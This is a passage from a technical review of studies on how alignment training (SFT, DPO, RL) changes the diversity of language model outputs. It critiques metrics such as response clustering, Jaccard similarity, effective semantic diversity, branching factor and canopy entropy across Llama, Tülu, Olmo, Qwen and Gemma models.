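For Zephyr, a drop of only 14 per cent in the number of groups would correspond to losing two thirds of the kinds of answer. When the number of groups is near its maximum, small measurement errors also produce large changes in the estimated number of kinds. Tülu 3's final model did not differ significantly from its base model, but the test could miss a real difference this close to the maximum.

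*The Alignment Tax* attributes the collapse in the Zephyr family to DPO, the last training stage, rather than to SFT. It bases this on the share of questions whose responses all fell into one group, which rose from 0 per cent to 1.5 per cent after SFT and 4 per cent after DPO, or 3 and 8 of the 200 questions. But the average number of groups fell about equally at the two stages, by 0.65 at SFT and 0.62 at DPO.

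Response length is a bigger problem for the Qwen result. The main comparison capped responses at 40 tokens. Raising the cap for the aligned model on the first 50 questions greatly changed the number of groups.

| Token limit | Average words | Groups out of 10 | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 | 69 | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 | 115 | 8.30 | 8% |

With 200 tokens, the aligned model is much closer to the 9.26 that the base model scored with 40. A likely reason is that its answers begin alike and diverge later, so cutting them short can make them look more uniform than they are. The extra groups could also come from different elaborations of one answer, so the increase doesn't prove that the content varied. The abstract gives a single-group rate of 33.5 per cent for 200 questions at the same limit, four times the rate in the table, so the two figures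 probably use different grouping rules.

The experiment is still evidence that something about the aligned model makes its short answers much more alike, since the base model had a single-group rate near zero at every length tested. But showing that alignment caused the large difference between these two released models would require matched prompt formats, a metric that counts different answers instead of different wordings, and enough samples to keep the base model's score away from the maximum. The results for Zephyr and Tülu 3 also show that the effect varied greatly between training recipes, so "alignment" is too broad a cause.

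### What counts as a base model

These base-to-aligned comparisons all treat the base model as the state before alignment, which is only partly true for recent models. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the base version of Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that included instruction data and worked reasoning, and finally extended it to handle longer texts.

A model pretrained partly on instruction data still fits the definition of a base model. But SFT also uses next-token prediction, so the boundary between late pretraining and SFT depends partly on what developers call each stage. If instruction data in pretraining had already made the answers more uniform, the Olmo 3 comparison understates the total loss of diversity.

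Instruction data can also make the comparison fairer. A base model that has seen many questions with answers is more likely to answer a question than to follow it with another question, so less of its diversity score should come from irrelevant text. Both effects shrink the measured gap, and the Olmo 3 scores alone aren't enough to separate them.

Comparisons between model families have a related problem. If one developer puts more instruction data into pretraining than another, a smaller drop in diversity at SFT may only mean that some of the change happened earlier. Karouzos and colleagues sampled only the finished base model. To measure how much diversity changed before the training labelled alignment, one could also sample a checkpoint from before the 100-billion-token stage, using the same story opening or worked examples to keep both models on task.

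## What the lost diversity consisted of

Comparing checkpoints can locate a drop in a diversity score, but it can't show whether users lost anything. An aligned model's responses can become more alike because it gives fewer useless answers, combines several good answers in one response, or stops giving some good answers. One group of researchers tried to separate these explanations by comparing the content of base and aligned answers, and another by counting only the outputs that pass a quality test.

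### Similarity and length in answers to open questions

Lake and colleagues used two sets of questions that allow more than one reasonable answer. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as "Is Pluto a planet?" LIMA-OE has 50 questions, mostly broad queries and requests for advice, which the researchers picked by hand from a larger collection.

They sampled five responses to each question and computed the average Jaccard similarity between the responses' word stems, excluding very common words. Higher similarity means less variety. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. URIAL here means the base model with example answers in its prompt.

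| Question set | Model | Similarity | Average words | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Llama 2 7B base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| ConflictingQA | Llama 2 7B base with URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 |
| ConflictingQA | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| ConflictingQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 4.37 |
| LIMA-OE | Llama 2 7B base | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| LIMA-OE | Llama 2 7B base with URIAL | 0.24 | 261 | 4.34 |
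| LIMA-OE | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |
| LIMA-OE | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | 355 | 4.90 |

Within the Llama family, similarity and length rise together, and length could account for much of the increase. Answers about one topic draw on a limited stock of relevant words. Suppose that stock contains $M$ equally likely stems and each answer uses $m$ of them at random. The expected Jaccard similarity is then about

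$$\frac{m}{2M - m}$$

If two answers draw their stems at random from a hypothetical stock of 300, their similarity is about 0.03 when each has 20 different stems and 0.33 when each has 150. Lengthening answers from 37 words to 412 could therefore produce a gap as large as the observed one, even if the model chose its words just as freely.

Length isn't the only influence on how similar a model's answers are. On ConflictingQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers are about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, yet they are more alike. The base version of Mistral 7B gives answers of almost the same length as GPT-3.5 Turbo's (103 words compared with 98), but their similarity to one another is only 0.17. These models come from different developers, so the difference could have many causes besides alignment.

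Two Mistral models allow a closer comparison. With URIAL, the base model averaged 186 words and a similarity of 0.24, while the aligned model averaged 178 words and 0.35, so average length can't explain the gap in similarity. The comparison is imperfect because the base model was version 0.1, the aligned model was version 0.2, and their prompts differed. These figures support a real difference in wording at similar lengths, but they don't show how much of the Llama gap comes from length.

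### Checking whether aligned answers leave anything out

Lake and colleagues then asked whether base answers contain useful information that aligned answers lack. For each Llama 2 Chat response, they sampled five responses from the base model, with and without URIAL, and measured how well the aligned response covered each.

The paper's lexical test computes the Jaccard similarity between the base and the aligned response, which is a poor measure of coverage when the lengths differ. In one example, the base model answers the Pluto question with "Pluto is **NOT** a planet." The aligned answer fully covers this point and adds the official definition, the history and the remaining debate. The similarity is only 0.02 because the aligned answer contains so many other words. The opposite claim, "Pluto is a planet", would probably score the same, since standard lists of common words to ignore include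 "not".

A short base answer therefore gets a low coverage score even if nothing is missing, and GPT-4 will often rate such an answer as unhelpful. Low coverage and low helpfulness would then be correlated simply because both depend on length.

The semantic test avoids this problem. GPT-4 rated, on a five-point scale, how much information in the base response was missing from the aligned one. It was instructed to ignore relevance, helpfulness and factual accuracy, and helpfulness was assessed with a separate prompt. On LIMA-OE, base responses with much new information tended to be unhelpful, while helpful ones mostly repeated information in the aligned response. Lake and colleagues conclude that the aligned model loses little high-quality information.

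That conclusion is plausible for common advice, but the test could easily miss uncommon advice. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the whole response, not of the missing advice. One of the invented base responses about sleep only says to ask a doctor about sleep apnoea. The aligned responses recommend a doctor but never name the condition. A judge might reasonably rate the short response low, although it could be the most useful one for a reader who has sleep apnoea.

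Five samples also contain few rare ideas. If a base model mentions an idea in 2 per cent of its responses, the chance that it appears at least once in five samples is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10 per cent. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which usually makes rare answers rarer.

Good coverage of individual base responses is not enough to show that one aligned response gathers the content of several. Suppose an aligned response has an 80 per cent chance of covering each of five base responses, independently of the others. It would cover all five only about 33 per cent of the time. A direct test would count the separate useful ideas in one aligned response and in the five base responses together.

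The result of such a count would also depend on how many times the user asks. If an aligned answer contains four tips and a base answer contains one, the aligned model offers more on the first request. But if later aligned answers repeat the same four tips while later base answers keep adding new ones, the base model eventually offers more.

The use of GPT-4 as a judge is another limitation. The researchers reviewed a small sample of its judgements and generally agreed with its rankings. They also argue that known biases, such as avoiding parts of the scale, don't matter when a fixed procedure ranks similar systems. But a preference for long, assistant-like answers would matter, because the base and aligned models differ in that respect. The main evidence also comes from a single 2023 model family.

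### From one-sided answers to balanced ones

ConflictingQA allows a more direct check on opinions. GPT-4 classified each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other" (off-topic or not an answer). Most base responses took one side, while Llama 2 Chat gave "both" answers much more often. Its five responses to a question also agreed with one another more often.

Lake and colleagues measured this agreement by the entropy of the five labels, which is 0 if all five match and 1.33 for the most even split among four possible labels. Five balanced answers therefore score 0 even though each presents two sides, while three "yes" answers and two "no" answers score 0.67 with only one side in each. This is the study's clearest evidence that variety moved from between responses to within them.

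Some of the base model's entropy may not reflect opinions. Three "yes" answers and two off-topic ones get 0.67, the same as three "yes" and two "no", because "other" counts as a label. A response labeled "both" also isn't necessarily a good answer. Asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, Llama 2 Chat first says that it does and then concludes that it doesn't necessarily. A judge could label that response "both", even though it contradicts itself instead of presenting two defensible views.

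### Whether a base model could have written the aligned answer

If alignment only selects and combines what the base model already produces, the right prompt should get the base model to give answers similar to the aligned model's. Lake and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 2 three example answers from Llama 2 Chat, each with a summary, and a GPT-4 summary of the target answer they wanted it to imitate. They sampled five responses and kept the highest Jaccard similarity between a response and the target.

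On LIMA-OE this averaged 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between Llama 2 Chat's own responses. On ConflictingQA it was 0.31, compared with 0.36. But the first figure in each comparison is for the best of five attempts, while the second is an average over pairs of responses. The average attempt on ConflictingQA reached only 0.25. The summary also supplied much of the content, so the experiment is good evidence that the base model can write such answers when told what to include, but weaker evidence that it would produce that content without help.

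### Counting different programs that run

One response can combine several pieces of advice, but a program computes one thing and a story usually follows one plot. If a model always returns the same program, that program doesn't contain the alternatives. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, studied such tasks and proposed *effective semantic diversity*, which counts different meanings among outputs that are good enough.

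Let $V(g)$ be 1 if output $g$ passes the quality test and 0 if it fails, and let $S(g)$ be its meaning. For a response set of $K$ outputs, the score is

$$\text{ESD} = \frac{\left|\{\, S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1 \,\}\right|}{K}$$

The numerator is the number of different meanings among the valid outputs. The denominator also includes the invalid outputs, so each one lowers the highest score the model can reach.

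The main experiment used 108 programming tasks adapted from competition problems. Each prompt describes the input, such as several rows of four numbers, but lets the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they give identical outputs on all the test inputs.

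This rule needs no embedding model or judge. Renaming the variables, or replacing a loop with recursion, doesn't create a new meaning. But trivial programs count. A program that returns 7 for every input is valid, and one that always returns 8 has a different meaning. The comparison also includes the type of the output, so returning 12 as a whole number and as a decimal counts as two meanings. In a further experiment, Shypula and colleagues required every program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. This removes most differences of type, and the results were broadly the same.

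### How a less varied model can score higher

An invented example shows how the score works. Four models each write ten programs. Model A writes only four valid programs, all with different meanings. Model B writes nine valid programs with five different meanings, one of which occurs three times, two twice and two once. Model C writes the same working program ten times. Model D writes that program five times, and its other five programs are broken.

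Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version, which averages a distance of 0 or 1 over all pairs of outputs. They introduced it because the simple count depends on the number of outputs, which varies if only valid ones are kept. In the main text, a pair with one valid and one invalid output has a distance of 1, but under the formula in the latest version's appendix, its distance is 0.

| Model | Valid programs | Different meanings | ESD | Different pairs among valid programs | Pairwise score, main text | Pairwise score, appendix |
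|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 0.50 | 86% | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Model B's valid programs are less varied than A's, but B has the higher ESD because it produces five usable ideas and A produces four. A preference-tuned model can have a higher ESD than an SFT model for the same reason.

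The main-text formula is flawed because it gives model D 0.56 and model C 0, even though both produce the same single idea and D fails half the time. The appendix definition gives both models 0, which fits the purpose of the metric. The mismatch shouldn't affect the main code results, which use the simple count, or the comparison of valid programs, which contains no mixed pairs, but it does affect anyone who copies the formula from the main text.

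### What changed between SFT and reinforcement learning

The study covers 19 models built on Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters). The SFT checkpoints and most of the DPO checkpoints come from Tülu 3 and its predecessor, Tülu 2. The reinforcement learning (RL) group contains the final Tülu 3 models and Llama 2 Chat. Every model received the task in three prompt formats: alone, with two worked examples, and with the same two examples plus an instruction to describe the program first.

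Post-trained models had higher effective semantic diversity on code than their base models, and far more of their programs ran. The table gives the changes from SFT to RL as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 or below -0.8 usually count as large.

| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | +2.49 | −3.12 |
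| Syntax | −2.43 | −0.28 (not significant) |
| Word sequences | −1.20 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Embedding distance | −2.29 | −2.25 |

The first row has the same pattern as models A and B. RL models produced more usable ideas in 32 attempts, but there was more repetition among their valid programs. With DPO instead of RL, neither change was statistically significant (+0.39 overall and −0.71 among valid programs).

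The second and third rows weaken one of the paper's main claims. Shypula and colleagues state in their abstract that preference tuning reduces syntactic diversity but preserves semantic diversity. That fits the results for all programs, valid or not. Among valid programs, however, there was no detectable change in the diversity of syntax or word sequences, and semantic diversity dropped substantially. Much of the apparent loss of diversity in form may therefore have come from programs that didn't work.

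The statistical evidence also comes from a single model family, Tülu 3. Comparing three RL models with SFT under three prompt formats gives nine pairs. The reported *p*-value of 0.004 is the lowest this test can produce with nine pairs, so all nine differences went the same way. But two of the three RL models share an SFT checkpoint, and the result may not hold for other training recipes.

The valid-only comparison starts from SFT models, so it can't show whether a base model's working programs vary more than an aligned model's. Karouzos and colleagues included the base model in their Olmo 3 comparison, and on most tasks, most of the loss of diversity remained when they considered only correct answers.

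### Stories and arguments scored by a model

The appendix extends the method to ten prompts each for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming. No program can check these outputs, so GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair. A strict version of the metric counts only pairs that pass fixed thresholds, although the printed formula includes a quality check for only one text in each pair. A softer version multiplies each pair's diversity by the quality of both texts.

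The table averages the paper's scores over the three prompt formats, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Quality | Diversity before filtering | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RL | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 29 | 51 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50 | 66 | 15.3 |
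| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 62 | 55 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B after DPO | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B after RL | 91 | 26 | 18.1 |

The SFT models clearly beat their base models on the combined score. After SFT, quality rises and diversity falls by about half, and the two changes almost cancel out. Shypula and colleagues write that RL models generally had higher effective semantic diversity than SFT models on these tasks, but their raw scores don't support that, because the RL model scores higher in only four of the nine comparisons.

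They also write that post-training consistently raised the score above the base model's. This is true of the Tülu models but not of the Llama models that Meta aligned itself. The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct each scored less than half as high as their base models, and both sizes of Llama 2 Chat also scored below their base models on average. One instruction-tuned model's quality score was 29, lower than the base model's 33, which is surprising enough to suggest a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Either way, these figures don't show that alignment in general increases the variety of good writing.

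### Whether quality belongs in a diversity score

The case for quality filtering is strong when many outputs are useless. In the code experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on the embedding metric, although very few of its programs ran. A developer who needs test programs or training examples will discard the broken ones, so their variety has no value. Filtering also stops a higher temperature from raising the score just by producing more failures.

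The objection is that the combined score hides how much diversity it trades for quality. Let $v$ be the share of valid outputs and $D_v$ the average distance among them. With the appendix definition, the pairwise score is approximately

$$v^2 D_v$$

Quality counts twice in the score because both outputs in a pair must be valid. If $v$ rises from 0.57 to 0.89, $v^2$ grows by a factor of 2.4, so diversity among the valid outputs could fall by 59 per cent without changing the score. The formula gives no evidence that users would accept this exchange.

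The quality threshold can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model writes ten story ideas, and eight are acceptable and all different, but only three of those are excellent. An aligned model writes ten excellent ideas, but only five are different. The base model scores 0.8 and the aligned model 0.5 if acceptable ideas count, but the base model falls to 0.3 and the aligned model stays at 0.5 if only excellent ones do.

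When a model judges quality, its biases also affect that threshold. The rubric for creative writing gives quality points for originality and for avoiding clichés, so a story's unusualness can count toward both quality and diversity. A judge biased toward the polished style of aligned models would instead raise those models' scores. The code experiment avoids both problems, but its quality test ignores whether a program is useful.

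The number of samples also matters. Suppose 30 per cent of a base model's programs are valid, and those are spread evenly over 200 meanings, while 90 per cent of an aligned model's programs are valid, and those are spread evenly over 30. The expected results for these invented models are as follows.

| Programs sampled | Base: valid | Base: different meanings | Aligned: valid | Aligned: different meanings |
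|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 9 | 29 | 19 |
| 320 | 96 | 76 | 288 | 30 |

The aligned model is the better choice for 32 samples but the worse one for 320. If checking a program takes almost no effort, a developer may prefer the model that fails more often but produces more distinct programs. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 samples per task and recommend studying whether some models stop producing new programs sooner than others.

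Scoring diversity and quality separately avoids having to decide how much one is worth relative to the other. *Beyond Surface Alignment* plots each model's diversity against its quality, so readers can see whether one model is better on both or whether they have to choose. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trains models for both goals at once and reports more varied content at similar quality in summarisation, stories, reasoning and instruction following. This suggests that responses can be more varied than ordinary training makes them and still be of high quality, although the added variety may not be the same as the base model's.

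## Measures that need no text similarity

To count distinct good answers, researchers need a rule for when two answers differ, and for long texts any such rule is debatable. Some avoid the problem by using tasks whose answers are a single word, number or choice. These answers vary little in length or layout, and anyone can check whether two match. Others compare no texts and work with the probabilities from which each token is sampled.

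### Colours, animals and politicians

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether a language model can stand in for a group of people in a psychology experiment. A realistic group contains individuals who differ from one another, so random variation in one individual's answers is not enough.

In their colour task, models gave the code of the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each of 150 simulated subjects answered twice. In an earlier study, people had done the same by clicking on one of 88 colour chips. Let $\Delta E$ be the perceived difference between two colours. The score for a word compares how much a subject's own two answers differ with how much different subjects' answers differ, averaged over $S$ subjects:

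$$d_w = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s} \frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

People scored 15.82 on average, because they agreed with themselves more than with one another. No model came near that.

The second task asked similarity questions about animals and about US politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical clustering model estimated the probability that the simulated subjects held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored well below both figures, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

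Murthy and colleagues created their simulated subjects by raising the temperature or by putting text before the question. The text was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, an unrelated sentence with its words scrambled, or a persona with an age, job and home town. The unrelated sentences, scrambled or not, increased the scores more than the personas did. In the concept task, two simulated subjects agreed with each other no more often than two people do, but the clustering model found little sign of distinct groups, so the models' answers varied a great deal but mostly at random.

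Aligned models scored lower on both tasks. In the regressions, alignment reduced the colour score by 0.495 and the probability of several concepts by 0.079. The colour effect is small next to the human score of 15.82, if the regression used the score's original scale. The main exception was Gemma, whose aligned version was not consistently less diverse than its base version across temperatures.

These results are weak evidence about base models. The study compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, and in four of them the "non-aligned" model had already been trained to follow instructions. The fifth pair included the base version of Llama 2, but the researchers left it out because at least 70 per cent of its answers were invalid on average in each task. They still conclude that aligned models are less diverse than "base or instruction fine-tuned" models, although no base model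 remains in the results. A fixed answer format removes differences in length and layout only if both models follow it.

As printed, the colour score's formula also can't distinguish a divided population from identical individuals who each answer at random. Suppose that half the subjects always answer red and the other half always answer blue, and that the two colours differ by $D$. Each subject's own answers differ by 0, and answers from different subjects differ by $D/2$ on average, so the score is $D/(2\sqrt{2})$. Now suppose that every subject picks red or blue with equal probability each time. Half of them give two answers that differ by 0, and the other half give two that differ by $D$. The population average is still $D/2$, so every subject is $D/2$ away from it and the score is again $D/(2\sqrt{2})$. This flaw matters less for this report's question, since a lower score still indicates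 less varied answers to the same prompt.

### Random numbers and guessing games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base and aligned models on random number generation, rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and creative writing, all tasks that reward unpredictable output. Base models consistently did better. Aligned models favoured the number 7 when every number should have been equally likely, and in some game states their next move was almost fully predictable. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

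When a model is asked for a random number, the correct distribution is known, which is not the case for metaphors or stories. If a model picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random, two draws should match 10 per cent of the time. Suppose an aligned model picks 7 in 60 per cent of its answers and spreads the rest evenly. Two draws then match 38 per cent of the time, and the effective number of choices (the exponential of the entropy) is 4.7 instead of 10. We can tell that this distribution is too narrow without an embedding model or human ratings.

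In games, the same fault can make a player lose more often. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit a player who chooses each move with probability one third. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

A model can favour certain numbers when picking one and still write long answers that differ. Suppose a story depends on five independent choices, such as its setting and main character, each as skewed as the choice in the invented number task. Two stories would share 1.9 of the five choices on average, compared with 0.5 if all options were equally likely. Readers would notice a favourite setting, but two stories would share all five choices less than 1 per cent of the time.

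The choices in a real story also depend on one another, since a story about pirates will probably take place at sea. And a model might have learned from its training examples to vary stories but not numbers, or the reverse. One-word tasks are therefore strong evidence that alignment can narrow a model's choices when length plays no part, but weak evidence about how much it narrows essays or advice. Of West and Potts's tasks, creative writing is the closest to ordinary use, but it is also the one that requires someone to judge originality.

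### The branching factor

Probabilities are available for answers of any length. The entropy formula for groups of answers, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, also works for a single step, where $p_i$ is now the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. In the earlier example with four tokens, the entropy is 0.96 at a temperature of 1 and 0.48 at a temperature of 0.5. Taking the exponential of each gives the effective number of tokens, which is 2.6 at the higher temperature and 1.6 at the lower.

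Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average this quantity over a whole response. They picture all possible responses as a tree that divides at every token. If $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy of responses of $N$ tokens to prompt $x$, the *branching factor* is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

A branching factor of 2 over ten tokens corresponds to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally likely responses.

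The researchers estimated it from 50 responses sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For short responses, they computed the entropy at every step. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the response gets longer.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, base models usually had a branching factor 2 to 5 times as high as their aligned versions. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where it could be as large as 12 compared with 1.2. The tasks included news writing, stories, exam questions and prompts made of random characters. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. (*Beyond Surface Alignment* contains the same study as a chapter, so it is not separate evidence.)

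The branching factor tends to fall as a response continues, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. Both kinds of model therefore become more predictable as they condition on their own output. A longer response contains more of these predictable later tokens, so a fair comparison has to use the same positions in both models' responses. When Yang and colleagues plotted the two models position by position, the gap in branching factor remained.

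They also measured how individual training stages changed the branching factor on story prompts. In OLMo 2, the stage that lowered it most differed between the two model sizes. SFT lowered it by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9 per cent for SFT and 25.6 per cent for DPO in the 13-billion-parameter model. In another openly released training pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with SFT and to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF.

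### What the gap in branching factor includes

The aligned models received their official chat templates, and Yun and colleagues found that a template alone lowers next-token entropy. Some of the gap therefore comes from the prompt format.

Another part may reflect a base model's uncertainty about what kind of text should follow a bare question. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea by letting Llama-3-70B, a base model, write most of a response. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, a smaller aligned model supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. The researchers conclude that alignment mainly steers a model towards predictable paths that the base model already contains. A few words were enough to make the base model predictable, but those words can determine the content of an answer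 as well as its style.

The gap also depends on the task and the sampling settings. The researchers sampled answers to science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at a temperature of 0.6. The branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.35 for the base version and 1.31 for the aligned version. Those gaps are only 2 to 3 per cent, although the base versions' branching factors were already near the minimum of 1. The gap of two to five times was measured on particular prompts at a temperature of 1.

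Even a small difference may matter in practice. On the same questions, changing from the default settings to a temperature of 1 without top-p reduced the 70B base model's accuracy from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, but the aligned version's only from 78.5 to 75.9. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B fell further, from 63.0 to 50.5 per cent, a relative loss of about 20 per cent, although Yang and colleagues summarise the loss for aligned models as under 10 per cent.

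Two models can have the same average branching factor even if their responses vary at different points. Suppose every response has two tokens. One model has two equally likely options at each step, and another has four equally likely options for the first token and only one for the second. Both models produce four equally likely responses and have a branching factor of 2, but the second model has twice as many options for the first token.

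### Adding length to the entropy

A per-token average leaves out how many tokens a response contains. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, propose a total instead. *Canopy Entropy* adds up the entropy of every step until the model stops, and averages the sum over responses and prompts:

$$\text{CE}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right] = H(N, Y \mid X)$$

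Here $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$, with stopping as one of the options, $N$ is the length, $Y$ the text and $X$ the prompt. The second equality means that the sum equals the entropy of complete responses. The chain rule of entropy splits it into two parts:

$$H(N, Y \mid X) = H(N \mid X) + H(Y \mid N, X)$$

The first part is uncertainty about how long the response will be, and the second is uncertainty about its content once the length is known.

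There are two ways to turn the total into a per-token figure. *Generation perplexity* divides it by the average length, so every token counts equally:

$$\text{GenPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\text{CE}^*}{\mathbb{E}[N]}\right)$$

The branching factor, as Cheng and colleagues define it, first computes the content entropy per token for each length, $r_N = H(Y \mid N, X)/N$, and then averages over responses:

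$$\text{BF} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}[r_N]\right)$$

Every response counts equally here, so a token in a short response has more weight than one in a long response.

Two hypothetical models show how the measures can disagree. Each writes a short response half the time and a long one half the time, and all options at a step are equally likely. A choice between two options therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four has 2 bits.

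| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Short response | 2 tokens, 16 options each | 10 tokens, 2 options each |
| Long response | 6 tokens, 4 options each | 20 tokens, 4 options each |
| Length entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Content entropy | (8 + 12)/2 = 10 bits | (10 + 40)/2 = 25 bits |
| Total entropy | 11 bits | 26 bits |
| Branching factor | 8 | 2.8 |
| Generation perplexity | 6.7 | 3.3 |

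The aligned model has far fewer options per token than the base model, but its responses are so much longer that its total entropy is more than twice as high. Its effective number of possible responses is $2^{26}$, or 67 million, compared with 2,048 for the base model.

Whether that makes the aligned model more diverse depends on what the options are. If most of its choices are between words such as "avoid" and "skip", its 67 million responses could all contain the same four tips about sleep. Total entropy removes one bias against long responses, but it increases with every extra sentence that a model can phrase in two ways.

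### When total entropy rises

Cheng and colleagues measured all three quantities for the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story generation, with 100 prompts each. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1, drawing each token from the 100 most likely.

Both per-token measures fell after alignment in all 12 combinations of model and task, but the size of the drop varied widely. On mathematics, Qwen's branching factor fell by 6 per cent and Gemma's by 77 per cent.

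Total entropy fell in 10 of the 12 combinations, and both exceptions were in story generation. The exceptions are explained by average length, which is the total entropy divided by the logarithm of the generation perplexity.

| Stories | Average tokens: base → aligned | Entropy per token: base → aligned | Total entropy: base → aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 330 → 1,120 | 2.08 → 0.80 | 692 → 892 |
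| Qwen3-8B | 350 → 550 | 1.27 → 0.82 | 445 → 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 660 → 440 | 2.00 → 1.08 | 1,320 → 471 |

Gemma's entropy per token dropped by more than 60 per cent, but its stories became more than three times as long. Qwen's increase of 2 per cent is well within the margin of error. Llama's aligned version wrote shorter stories than its base version, so length and entropy per token both reduced its total.

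Gemma's increase depends on the set-up. When Cheng and colleagues allowed the 5,000 most likely tokens instead of 100, the increase shrank from 29 per cent to 4 per cent, with a standard error of 7, because the cut-off at 100 had left out more of the base model's entropy than the aligned model's. When they put five worked examples in the prompt, total entropy fell in all 12 combinations, and Gemma's fell by 46 per cent on stories. This study therefore gives only weak evidence that total entropy rises, though a rise is clearly possible.

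### Length and entropy within one model

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on two other results. The first is the correlation, among responses to the same prompt, between a response's length and its average entropy per token. Cheng and colleagues interpret a positive correlation as a sign that longer responses stay informative, and a negative one as a sign that they become redundant.

The correlation was higher in the aligned version in 11 of the 12 combinations. For Qwen on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61. The changes were smaller on stories, where Llama's correlation rose only from −0.24 to −0.13.

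A fixed opening could produce such a change without making the rest of a response any more informative. Suppose the first ten tokens of every aligned response are the same and each later token has an entropy of 0.5. The average entropy per token is then 0.25 for a response of 20 tokens and 0.45 for one of 100. Suppose also that a base model has an entropy of 2 for each of the first ten tokens, because the kind of text is not yet determined, and 0.5 after that. Its average falls from 1.25 at 20 tokens to 0.65 at 100. The correlation between length and average entropy is therefore positive for the aligned model and negative for the base model, even though their later tokens have the same entropy. Yang and colleagues found that the gap is widest at the start of a response, which fits this explanation, but neither study tests it.

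The sign of the correlation can also change for base models. With 5,000 candidate tokens instead of 100, the correlation for the base version of Llama rose from −0.24 to 0.20 on stories and from −0.26 to 0.12 on sentence completion, so the description of long base responses as redundant no longer fits these two cases. The aligned versions still had higher correlations in 11 of the 12 combinations. With five examples in the prompt, the correlation increased in 9 of the 12.

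### Entropy as a predictor of varied meaning

The second result concerns how well entropy predicts semantic diversity. Cheng and colleagues measured semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between responses, so this part of the study does depend on embeddings. They regressed this distance on entropy per token, adjusting for length, task, prompt and model family. The slope was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for aligned models, 2.9 times as steep.

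The paper's abstract describes this as nearly tripling the "correlation strength", but a slope measures how much the predicted distance changes when entropy rises by a fixed amount, while a correlation measures how closely the points follow the line. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 5.2 across the paper's checks. The lowest value came from the only check without embeddings, in which a language model judged whether pairs of responses had the same meaning.

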